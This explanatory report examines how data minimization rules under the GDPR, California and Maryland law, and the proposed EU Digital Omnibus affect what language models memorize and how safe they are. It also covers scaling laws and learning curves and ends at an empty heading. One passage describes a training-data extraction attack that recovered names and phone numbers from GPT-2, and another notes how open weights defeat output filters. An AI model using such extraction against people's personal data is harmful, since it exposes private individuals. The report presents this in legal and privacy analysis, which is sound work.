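# How data minimization law affects what AI models learn and how safe they are

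## What the law limits and how a model learns

Data minimization is a rule of data protection law under which an organisation may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including phone numbers, hospital records, IP addresses and browsing histories. *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn* (Francis, 2025) traces the idea in the United States back to the Privacy Act of 1974, long before modern AI. The rule suits files and registers, where each person's details are stored separately.

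Developers train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on text from a large part of the public web, and information about people appears throughout that text. Removing personal data could change much of what a model learns or almost nothing, depending on which data is removed and what the model would have learned from it.

A model might learn a private person's phone number from the one web page that lists it, and a celebrity's birthday from thousands of pages. It might also learn how to write an email, which is a general skill rather than a fact about anyone, from a vast amount of text.

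### Three legal limits

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018 and formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 5 contains two of the limits that matter for AI training.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. A shop that asked for a phone number to arrange a delivery needs a further justification to use the number for something unrelated. Scientific research and statistics do not count as incompatible uses if the organisation applies certain safeguards.

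Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The rule sets no maximum quantity. CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, points out in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) that even one item can be too much if the purpose does not require it, while a very large dataset can be lawful. Under Article 5(2), the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a developer who wants a phone number in the training data has to justify including it.

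Article 17 of the same *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* sets out the right to erasure. A person can require an organisation to delete personal data about them on any of several grounds: the data is no longer needed for its purpose, the person has withdrawn the consent on which its use relied, the person objects and no reason overrides the objection, or the organisation used the data unlawfully. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data for freedom of expression, legal claims, certain public health purposes, or research that erasure would seriously impair.

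All of this wording dates from 2016. The European Commission has since proposed amending the GDPR. In February 2026, EU governments were negotiating over a draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

The California Consumer Privacy Act similarly requires a business's use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. In *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-01* (2024), the California Privacy Protection Agency directs businesses to start from the minimum information that the purpose requires, and to weigh possible harm to consumers and available safeguards. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe two provisions that differ from the GDPR and matter a great deal for web text. The act excludes publicly available information, including details that a person has lawfully made public, and its right to delete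 mainly covers data that the business collected directly from the person. A phone number that its owner posted on an open web page can therefore fall under the GDPR but outside the California act.

By Francis's count, nineteen US states, including California, passed general privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. Fourteen of them limit a company to collecting the data that its disclosed purposes reasonably require. Critics object that a company can then collect nearly anything if its privacy notice is broad enough. Maryland's law is stricter and ties collection to the product or service the customer has asked for. CIPL finds comparable limits in Brazil, India, Canada and Japan, and similar official advice in Singapore.

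### From web pages to weights

A model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program runs through the collected text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

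After pretraining comes fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on much smaller sets of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, human ratings of rival answers, and refusals of harmful requests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this second stage post-training and say it often aims to reduce hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce. A model learns how to write an email mostly in pretraining, but it learns in fine-tuning to write one when a user asks, and to refuse to help a stranger track somebody down.

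Each update changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the same weights serve for phone numbers, birthdays and emails, so the phone number isn't stored separately under its owner's name. A clerk can find and delete a row in a database, but there is no clean way to identify one piece of information in a trained model's weights and delete it, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The training dataset can be edited like a database, so a developer can remove the page there and train a new model, at great expense. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, counted that expense among the main practical obstacles to both principles for recommendation and profiling systems, even before ChatGPT was released. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning,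 and lawyers still disagree about whether the right to erasure extends to the weights at all.

A language model is too small to hold a full copy of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if the whole file were used only to store text, it would hold less than a fiftieth of a bit per token.

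The amount a model actually stores is smaller still. Morris and colleagues measured it by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a later experiment with random labels that gave about 0.8 bits per weight. The figure therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and neither result is a proven ceiling.

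A model cannot store the whole web, but it has ample room for any one phone number on it. Ten random digits contain about 33 bits of information, which would take nine or ten weights to store on the higher estimate of capacity and about forty on the lower.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples. General learning is whatever carries over to text that the model has never met. The output alone does not always reveal which of them is at work. Morris and colleagues give the case of a model that correctly answers what 2 to the power of 100 is: it may have stored the line, or it may be able to do the sum. Their way out is to compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns of the language:

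memorized bits in a text = H(text, given the reference model) − H(text, given both models)

Here H is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of the text that someone could write using the named models. In practice, Morris and colleagues calculate H from probabilities, since a text to which a model assigns a high probability needs only a short code.

Suppose the reference model has learned what phone numbers look like but not whose number is whose. It treats every ten-digit number as equally likely, so encoding the right one takes about 33 bits. If the trained model gives the right number a probability of one half, encoding it takes only one bit. The difference of 32 bits is what the trained model has memorized. Both models give an ordinary opening line of an email about the same probability, so the difference for that line is close to zero.

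For real text, Morris and colleagues use a reference model trained on a much wider range of data. That model will probably have learned a celebrity's birthday too, so the birthday would count as general knowledge on this measure, even though it is personal data under the GDPR. The technical distinction between memorizing and generalizing therefore does not match the legal distinction between personal and other data, and a model that passes a test for memorized text may still answer questions about a named person.

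How much a model memorizes depends on how much else it has to learn. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text in passages of 64 tokens, after carefully removing duplicates. With very small datasets, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the data outgrew the models' capacity, the share of passages they could complete fell, until they completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen. This is reassuring for an average page, but less so for a phone number that several directories have copied, because the real web, unlike this dataset, is full of duplicates.

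How often a fact appears in the training data also affects how likely a model is to get it wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a base model with well-calibrated probabilities will get arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, wrong at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Birthdays and phone numbers are examples of such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. The proof gives no such reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times, or on systematic matters like arithmetic. So the model should be fairly reliable on the celebrity's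 birthday, and more reliable still at the email skill.

A model can still retain the phone number that appeared once, because the proof concerns the error rate over a whole class of facts, not each individual fact. Bogen and colleagues note that most of what useful models learn is general, but that the models also memorize some of their training data almost exactly. A user who asks for the number may get the real one, an invented one or a refusal, and often cannot tell whether a number is real. Either number can be a problem for the person concerned, and the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

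### Five things a limit might change

The phrase "what a model learns" is too broad for judging a legal limit, because at least five different things could change when a developer removes data, and data protection law is meant to affect only some of them.

| What might change | An example | Does data protection law aim at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory | The model reproduces the line with the phone number | Yes, where the text contains personal data |
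| Facts about people | The model gives the celebrity's birthday, in any wording | Yes |
| General ability | The model writes a competent email | No |
| Dangerous knowledge | The model can explain how to make a biological weapon | No |
| Safe behaviour | The model refuses to explain it, or refuses to help a stalker | Not directly, though the data for teaching and checking it often contains personal data |

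A measure can change one of these without changing the others. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimization in machine learning, distinguishes between using fewer records and keeping less detail in each record. A developer could remove the phone number from the training data by dropping the whole page or by blanking out the ten digits. Dropping the page also loses some ordinary prose, which hardly matters for one page but might matter for a hundred million. With either method, the model can still learn the celebrity's birthday from thousands of other pages. A developer could also leave the data alone and add a filter that blocks phone numbers in the model's answers, which makes the system behave more safely without changing the model's weights.

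The gap between privacy and safety is clearest with dangerous knowledge. A scientific paper on virus design is mostly not about any person, but it does carry its authors' names. A developer who removes the names has minimized personal data but kept the method. Removing the whole paper goes further but may still not be enough. Bogen and colleagues distinguish discrete items, such as one paper, from general concepts, such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which a model can piece together from many texts that look harmless individually. An erasure request applies to discrete items about one person, so it is poorly suited to removing a concept.

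Limits on personal data could also make a model's behaviour less safe. Developers teach and check safe behaviour with material such as records of abuse and logs of real conversations, which are full of personal data. CIPL, a law firm's think tank, argues that developers may need more personal data, even sensitive data, to find and correct bias. Biega and Finck, even though they defend data minimization, report that studies have found that removing sensitive attributes makes it harder to audit a system for fairness. In principle, a strict limit could protect the owner of the phone number and also weaken the model's refusals, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

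A developer or regulator first has to decide whether the law covers the training data and the model, and how much data the purpose requires. The next tasks are to keep personal details out, carry out erasure requests on a trained model, and test whether the information is gone. The safety tasks are to remove dangerous knowledge by limiting training data, test whether removing harmful text makes a model less safe, and secure lawful access to the data that safety work needs. The last task is to choose a remedy when a developer has trained a model unlawfully.

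## Deciding whether the training data and the model fall under the law

A developer in the EU has to answer three questions: whether the dataset contains personal data, which legal ground covers its use, and whether the trained model is itself personal data. The third question needs a separate answer from the first two. Training on a web page that contains somebody's phone number requires a legal ground, but the finished model may retain so little about anyone that the GDPR does not apply to it.

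### Personal data in the dataset

Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, contains the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used", by the developer or anybody else, to identify the person. Information falls outside the law if it never concerned an identifiable person, like a table of boiling points, or if somebody has anonymized it so thoroughly that nobody could reasonably trace it back to a person.

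Replacing names with codes usually doesn't make data anonymous. A hospital that gives each patient a number and keeps the key has pseudonymized its records, but it can still look up the patient, so the records remain personal data for the hospital. It is harder to decide whether they are also personal data for an AI developer who doesn't have the key.

A crawl of the open web is an easy case because it will contain personal data such as names, contact details and gossip. Under the GDPR, a phone number remains personal data even if its owner posted it publicly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, confirms in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the GDPR applies whenever scraping includes collecting or storing personal data. The regulation can also apply to developers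 outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

A phone number in a document does not bring the surrounding text under the GDPR. If a developer could remove every item about a living person, the GDPR would not restrict what they did with the rest. Nobody can do this perfectly for billions of pages, so the developer of a general language model also has to consider the legal grounds for processing personal data.

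### A legal ground for training

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data and does not rank them. Consent is the best known, but a developer has no practical way to ask everyone whose details appear on the web. Most private developers who scrape the web therefore rely on legitimate interest, which allows them to use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest, adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, warn against choosing this ground merely because it looks less demanding. Before using the data, the developer must assess whether the use meets these conditions and record the assessment in writing.

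The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) had already applied the three steps of this assessment to AI. First, the developer names the interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The board's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. Even early in development, authorities should expect some detail about the purpose, such as the type of model, its intended abilities and whether the developer intends to sell it. Someone who gathers text in case it proves useful one day would struggle to meet that standard.

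Data minimization is part of the next test, necessity. The developer has to show that using the data will serve the interest and that there is no less intrusive way to serve it. The EDPB tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data and whether it is proportionate. For a chatbot that helps people write emails, the private phone number fails this test, since the model can learn what phone numbers look like from invented ones. The celebrity's birthday is easier to defend if answering questions about public figures is part of the stated purpose. A broad purpose therefore makes more data necessary.

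The wording of the necessity test also helps developers justify using more data. In its final guidelines, the EDPB asks whether other means could reasonably achieve the interest "just as effectively". A developer can argue that a model trained on less data would be worse, and an authority then needs evidence of how much worse. The EDPB accepts, for instance, that correcting bias can require personal data if the developer has named that purpose and synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on using sensitive data to correct bias.

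The last step balances the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. The factors the EDPB lists include whether the data was public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether they know that their data is online. Protective measures can improve the balance for the developer, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. People also keep the right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons that override the objection.

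Passing all three steps is not enough for special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or ethnicity. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless a separate exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but the EDPB points out that data can be publicly accessible without the person having made it so. For example, a relative might blog about a patient's diagnosis. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together in bulk and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Applying this literally to web crawls would make most pretraining in Europe very difficult to justify, which helps explain the pressure for reform.

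### Whether the model is personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, people may be able to demand access to that data or its erasure, and everyone who downloads an open-weight model takes on legal duties. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR covers the training and users' later conversations with the system, but not the weights themselves.

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether AI models trained on personal data count as anonymous. National authorities had no common position at the time. The EDPB answered that December that not every such model can be treated as anonymous, and that models designed to provide personal data from their training never can. Examples include a model that imitates a particular person's voice and a model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks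 about a specific person.

For all other models, the EDPB set a test with two conditions. A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the training data, given the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that somebody could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

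Direct extraction means recovering the data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. Whether a means is reasonable depends on its cost, the time it takes, the available technology, any other information an attacker might hold, and who can access the model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods.

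The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB describes what authorities may consider:

| Evidence | What an authority can look for |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Selection criteria that limited personal data, and the exclusion of unsuitable sources |
| Preparation of the data | Anonymizing, pseudonymizing and filtering, or reasons for doing without them |
| Training method | Techniques that keep a model from fitting its examples too closely, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence |
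| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries |
| Audits | Code reviews and other checks that the developer built the model as planned |
| Attack tests | The range, frequency and quality of attempts to recover training data |
| Documents | Risk assessments, test reports and the ratio of training data to weights |

No item on the list is conclusive. An output filter does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting data directly, and resisting today's known attacks does not prove that a model would resist others. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully, in three scenarios that differ in whether personal data remains in the model and who uses it next.

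### The Hamburg view

The data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, had reached a very different conclusion five months earlier. In its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, it argued that language models do not store personal data. Many tokens are only fragments of words, and the model retains mathematical relations between them. On this view, a fragment of a surname in the weights does not identify anyone, unlike an IP address, which can be matched to a subscriber. A name appears only when the system assembles an output.

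Under the Hamburg thesis, merely storing a language model is not a use of personal data. People can direct requests for access or erasure at a system's inputs and outputs, but not at the model. Also under this thesis, a developer's unlawful training of a model does not by itself make it unlawful for another company to use it. The authority did not exempt training, which still needs a legal ground.

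The thesis is largely right about how a model stores information, since the weights contain no row with the phone number in it. But the EDPB objects that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, as long as software can recover it. Experiments by Morris and colleagues support this objection, since they were able to measure what a model had memorized, however widely training had spread it over the weights.

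In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which the EDPB cites, Carlini and colleagues recovered personal information from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had the model generate large amounts of text, picked out passages it seemed to have memorized, and found hundreds that matched the training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, including details that appeared in only one training document. Hamburg's paper argues that such attacks can take disproportionate effort and that a correct output does not prove storage. Both points are fair in individual cases, but neither supports a rule for all language models. The effort varies from model to model, and a model that outputs a person's correct ten-digit phone number is very unlikely to have guessed it at random.

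The board's test is hard to meet because the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model trained on the web has learned from text about a very large number of people. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest that such a model retains little of the average page, but they cannot rule out that it has retained one person's phone number.

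The celebrity's birthday is a bigger obstacle for developers. A capable chatbot will give it to anyone who asks, without any attack, so the second condition fails for that celebrity. Technical measures of memorization may class the birthday as general knowledge, but the legal test has no exception for general knowledge. The answer does not have to be correct either, because the EDPB counts inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and these were still statements about him.

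The evidence on memorization therefore fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than Hamburg's general rule. But few general-purpose chatbots would probably count as anonymous under the board's test. The models with a realistic chance of passing are narrow ones, trained on data from many people for tasks that don't require revealing anything about any of them.

### The EU reform

EU lawmakers are now considering changes that bear on all three questions. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* treats three of its provisions as central for AI, and two of them concern whether training is lawful. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive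 data that ends up in training sets. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

In April 2026, a compromise text in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, explicitly rejected the first proposal, Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The idea returned under the Irish presidency as Article 88bis. When a draft leaked in September, ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, published *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), which urged governments to reject it. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the member states' ambassadors considered a text on 7 October without adopting it and agreed on a revised one on 21 October. The revised text, document ST 14756/2026, is the Council's negotiating position and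 not yet law.

Article 88bis allows a developer to use personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already do this on a disputed legal basis, and that the new article would settle the dispute. Cornelißen argues that the balancing step still applies because it is part of legitimate interest.

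In April the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting the Council's exception for sensitive data to "incidental and residual" cases, and the October text does so. A developer may not set out to collect health data under this exception, but some may remain in the training data. A developer who finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

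Under this second-best option, the developer could suppress personal data instead of removing it, so the diagnosis from the relative's blog could stay in the weights as long as no user ever saw it. A filter might be enough for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but it is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could comply, because publishing the weights gives third parties whatever is in them.

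The governments rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Part of the Commission's idea survives in a new Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymized data would not count as personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people behind it, but would count again once that party passed it to someone who can. An AI developer who buys pseudonymized hospital records without the key that links them to patients could then fall outside the GDPR for that dataset.

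The case for the reform is mainly economic. White quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, promising lower compliance costs and more innovation. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Legal certainty is another argument for the reform, since a developer who cannot tell whether training is lawful may train elsewhere or not at all.

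Max Schrems's privacy organisation, noyb, rejects all of this. Its *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and reads Article 88bis as presuming that the developer's interest prevails. The article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they typed into a chat decades ago. The organisation also does not expect European firms to gain much, since most lack the data and capital of their American competitors.

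Cornelißen and noyb disagree about whether the new article only names a legal ground or also decides the balance. If it only names the ground, a developer would still have to show necessity, and data minimization would remain part of the assessment. If it also decides the balance, as noyb reads it, Article 5(1)(c) would still require data to be limited to what is necessary, because that rule applies whatever the legal ground. But an authority would lose the balancing step, in which it can refuse a use that is necessary but unfair.

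The added safeguards provide less new protection than they appear to. The Council's text refers to the right to object and the duty to take protective measures, but as noyb points out, both already apply to training based on legitimate interest. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to object to all AI training, whatever its legal basis. That would be new, but few developers who scrape the web rely on a basis other than legitimate interest.

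Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The votes did not consistently reflect concern for privacy. Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and a prior assessment of the effects, but it had also pushed to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR. According to Ströbele Romero, Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected to a special rule for AI in a law that is supposed to be technology-neutral. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, which is close to the existing necessity test.

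Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which it aims to adopt in February 2027. Salla shares responsibility for the file with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who said at a consumer group's event that she would accept no compromises on data protection. In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

Since the Council's vote, the main news has come from critics. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the law professor Douwe Korff welcomes the retreat on the definition of personal data but warns that attempts to revive the proposed change continue. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported on 17 November that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the package would weaken employees' data rights. Turki adds that the Commission proposed the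 package without a full impact assessment, which leaves little official evidence for the promised economic gains.

### California and Maryland

Similar questions arise under the privacy laws of California and Maryland, but both laws exclude publicly available information, which includes much of the web. California's law addresses the model itself more directly than EU law does. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 provides, contrary to the Hamburg view, that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting such information.

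Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, ties data collection to the product or service a consumer requested and allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to provide it. A company that wanted to train a general model on its customers' messages would find this rule harder to satisfy than one tied to its own privacy notice, because the customers requested only a messaging app.

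### Three models under the GDPR

Suppose a bank trains a credit model on the income and repayment records of 100,000 past borrowers to predict whether new applicants will repay. The dataset is clearly personal data. The bank can name a precise interest and show that repayment history serves it, but the borrowers' phone numbers would add nothing.

The trained model may well be anonymous. It is meant to assess new applicants, not to provide information about past borrowers, and only employees can use it. If it is a simple formula with twenty weights, it can also store very little. At 3.6 bits per weight, the figure Morris and colleagues measured for language models, it could hold 72 bits, about as much as two phone numbers. A large neural network trained on a few thousand borrowers would need much more testing. Even if the model is anonymous, the bank must still comply with the GDPR when using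 it, because each new applicant's details and score are personal data. The Court of Justice also held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision about a person if lenders rely on it heavily.

A developer who trains a general chatbot on the web faces more difficulty at every stage. The data includes personal and sensitive details about people who have never heard of the company. The developer can claim legitimate interest as its legal basis, but must explain why it needed to keep details such as private phone numbers. The model will answer questions about celebrities, so a claim that it is anonymous will probably fail. If the developer also publishes the weights, output filters will not protect the data from anyone who examines the model directly.

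The third developer trains a protein model, which learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can then propose new ones. Public databases hold vast numbers of these sequences from bacteria, viruses, plants and animals. A protein from a virus does not relate to any living person. The database entries may name the scientists who submitted them, but the developer can delete those names without making the model worse. The developer also leaves out sequences from identifiable patients, because genetic data is a special category of personal data.

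After that, the dataset contains no personal data, so the questions of legal ground and anonymity do not arise. Yet this could be the most dangerous of the three models if somebody used it to design a toxin or make a virus more harmful. The GDPR does not limit that kind of knowledge, because its rules on data minimization, purpose limitation and erasure apply only to personal data. California's and Maryland's laws also cover only personal data.

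Most dangerous text contains no personal data either. Some does, such as a document that gives the home address and daily routine of a possible target, or disease research that includes patients' records. But a data protection authority inspecting the developer of the protein model would have no power under the GDPR to order the removal of the virus sequences from the training data, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

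## Deciding how much data is necessary and what less data costs

Data minimization laws do not quantify how much data is necessary, so developers and authorities need a way to measure it. The obvious way is to train the model on less data and see how much worse it performs. Researchers have worked out this method in detail for small, narrow models. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, but some developers have trained language models without text from websites whose owners object, and their results give some idea of how much such limits reduce performance.

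### Making "necessary" measurable

The bank with 100,000 past borrowers could train four credit models, on 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and all 100,000 records, and test each on other borrowers. Suppose the models get 12.0%, 11.0%, 10.6% and 10.5% of their predictions wrong. Plotted against the number of records, these results form a learning curve, which is steep at first and then almost flat. Adding the last 50,000 records lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, or 100 fewer mistakes per 100,000 applicants. The bank and the authority can then argue about whether avoiding those 100 mistakes justifies using 50,000 more people's records, which the curve cannot settle.

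Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal rule into an optimization problem. Picture the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of information. A second table of the same size, B, records for every cell whether the developer keeps it (1) or blanks it out. The problem is then:

make the number of 1s in B as small as possible, while

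J(model trained on the reduced data) − J(model trained on all the data) ≤ α

Here J is the model's average error on the full dataset, and α is the largest loss of quality the developer will accept. Because B applies to individual cells, the bank could keep one borrower's employment history and drop another's. Ganesh and colleagues consider this closer to the law than dropping the same column for everyone, because a detail that is irrelevant for one applicant may be critical for another.

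There are too many possible versions of B to try them all. Even a table with 20 cells has more than a million, so Ganesh and colleagues compared several approximation methods. On data from a bank's telemarketing campaign covering 11,162 customers, the best method was an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidates and keeps varying the most successful ones. It could cut the training data to 18.75% of its original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. But the model was a simple statistical formula with one narrow task, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for a language model.

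Ganesh and colleagues also ran the algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the table each time. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%, which suggests that there was no core of indispensable entries. If many different quarters of the table work equally well, the bank needs a quarter of the table but no particular customer's entry. This is awkward for a law that limits data to what is necessary, because the test gives the bank no reason to keep one customer's details rather than another's.

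A smaller dataset is not always more private. In an experiment with 1,797 images of handwritten digits, Ganesh and colleagues simulated an attacker who holds a complete image and looks for its match in the reduced data. They scored the attack from 0 to 1, where 1 means the right match always comes first. For most methods of reducing the data, the score stayed close to 1 even with about 80% of the data removed. Deleting whole records at random worked better on this measure, since nobody can re-identify a record that no longer exists. Adjusting a method to prefer removing features with many unique values cut the risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A developer who only counts deleted entries could therefore remove thousands of harmless ones and still keep identifying details such as phone numbers.

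### Knowing when to stop collecting

The definition that Ganesh and colleagues use has a practical drawback: the bank must hold the full dataset before it can find out how little of it was necessary. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, proposed a rule that a developer can apply while still collecting. The developer gathers a small batch, trains the model on samples of different sizes, fits a learning curve to the results and estimates how much one more record would help. Collection stops when the slope of the curve falls below a threshold t:

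stop when (improvement in performance) / (one additional record) ≤ t

Learning curves usually have three phases: poor results with very little data, then steady improvement, then diminishing returns. Shanmugam and colleagues fitted each phase separately with a power law, a curve of the form a·x^(−b), where x is the number of records. They argue that a developer who keeps collecting personal data in the phase of diminishing returns will struggle to show that the data is necessary.

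They tested the rule on systems that predict how users will rate films and local businesses. In one test on business ratings, the rule was to stop collecting data once another rating would lower the squared error by less than 0.0000002. Based on the full results, the right place to stop was at 42% of the data. The rule stopped at 41% when it used the three-phase curve and at 62% when it used a single power law, the more common choice. The power law extended the steep middle of the curve into the flat part, so it predicted improvements that didn't occur.

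The agreement between 41% and 42% makes the method look more exact than it is. In the same test, the right stopping point moved to 35% with batches of 0.5% of the data instead of 2%, and to 47% with batches of 7%. The threshold is also a choice. An authority would therefore do better to ask for the whole curve than for the developer's chosen stopping point.

A dishonest developer could also evade the rule through its choice of model. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that a company could choose a type that needs a lot of personal data, and its learning curve would then show that the data was necessary. CIPL reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects developers who can reach the same result by several technical methods to use the one that needs the least personal data. To meet this expectation, the bank would have to compare learning curves for several kinds of model,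 including simple ones.

### What a scaling law predicts for a language model

Training a large language model several times over just to draw a learning curve would cost far too much. Developers instead use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. A widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

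L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. A, B and α here are unrelated to the symbols in the previous definition. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

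Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. The data term is 410.7 / (15 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.0840, and the total loss is about 1.949. With 10% of the tokens gone, D falls to 13.5 trillion and the data term rises to 0.0865. With half of them gone, it rises to 0.1020. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later re-fitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found different constants, which give smaller effects:

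| Tokens removed | Rise in loss, original fit | Rise in loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.009 |

On the original fit, removing a tenth of the data lowers the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 0.25%, and removing half lowers it by about 1.8%. The developer could make up for this by giving the model about 4% more weights in the first case and 38% more in the second. Halving the data is therefore a real but manageable burden for the developer.

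The calculation is only an illustration. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on far less than 15 trillion tokens, so it may not hold at this size. The calculation also assumes that the developer removes tokens at random, which no privacy rule requires. The increase in loss also depends heavily on how much data the developer starts with. For a model trained on only 10 billion tokens, halving the data would raise the loss by about 0.14 under the original fit, nearly eight times as much as in the example.

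### What an average can hide

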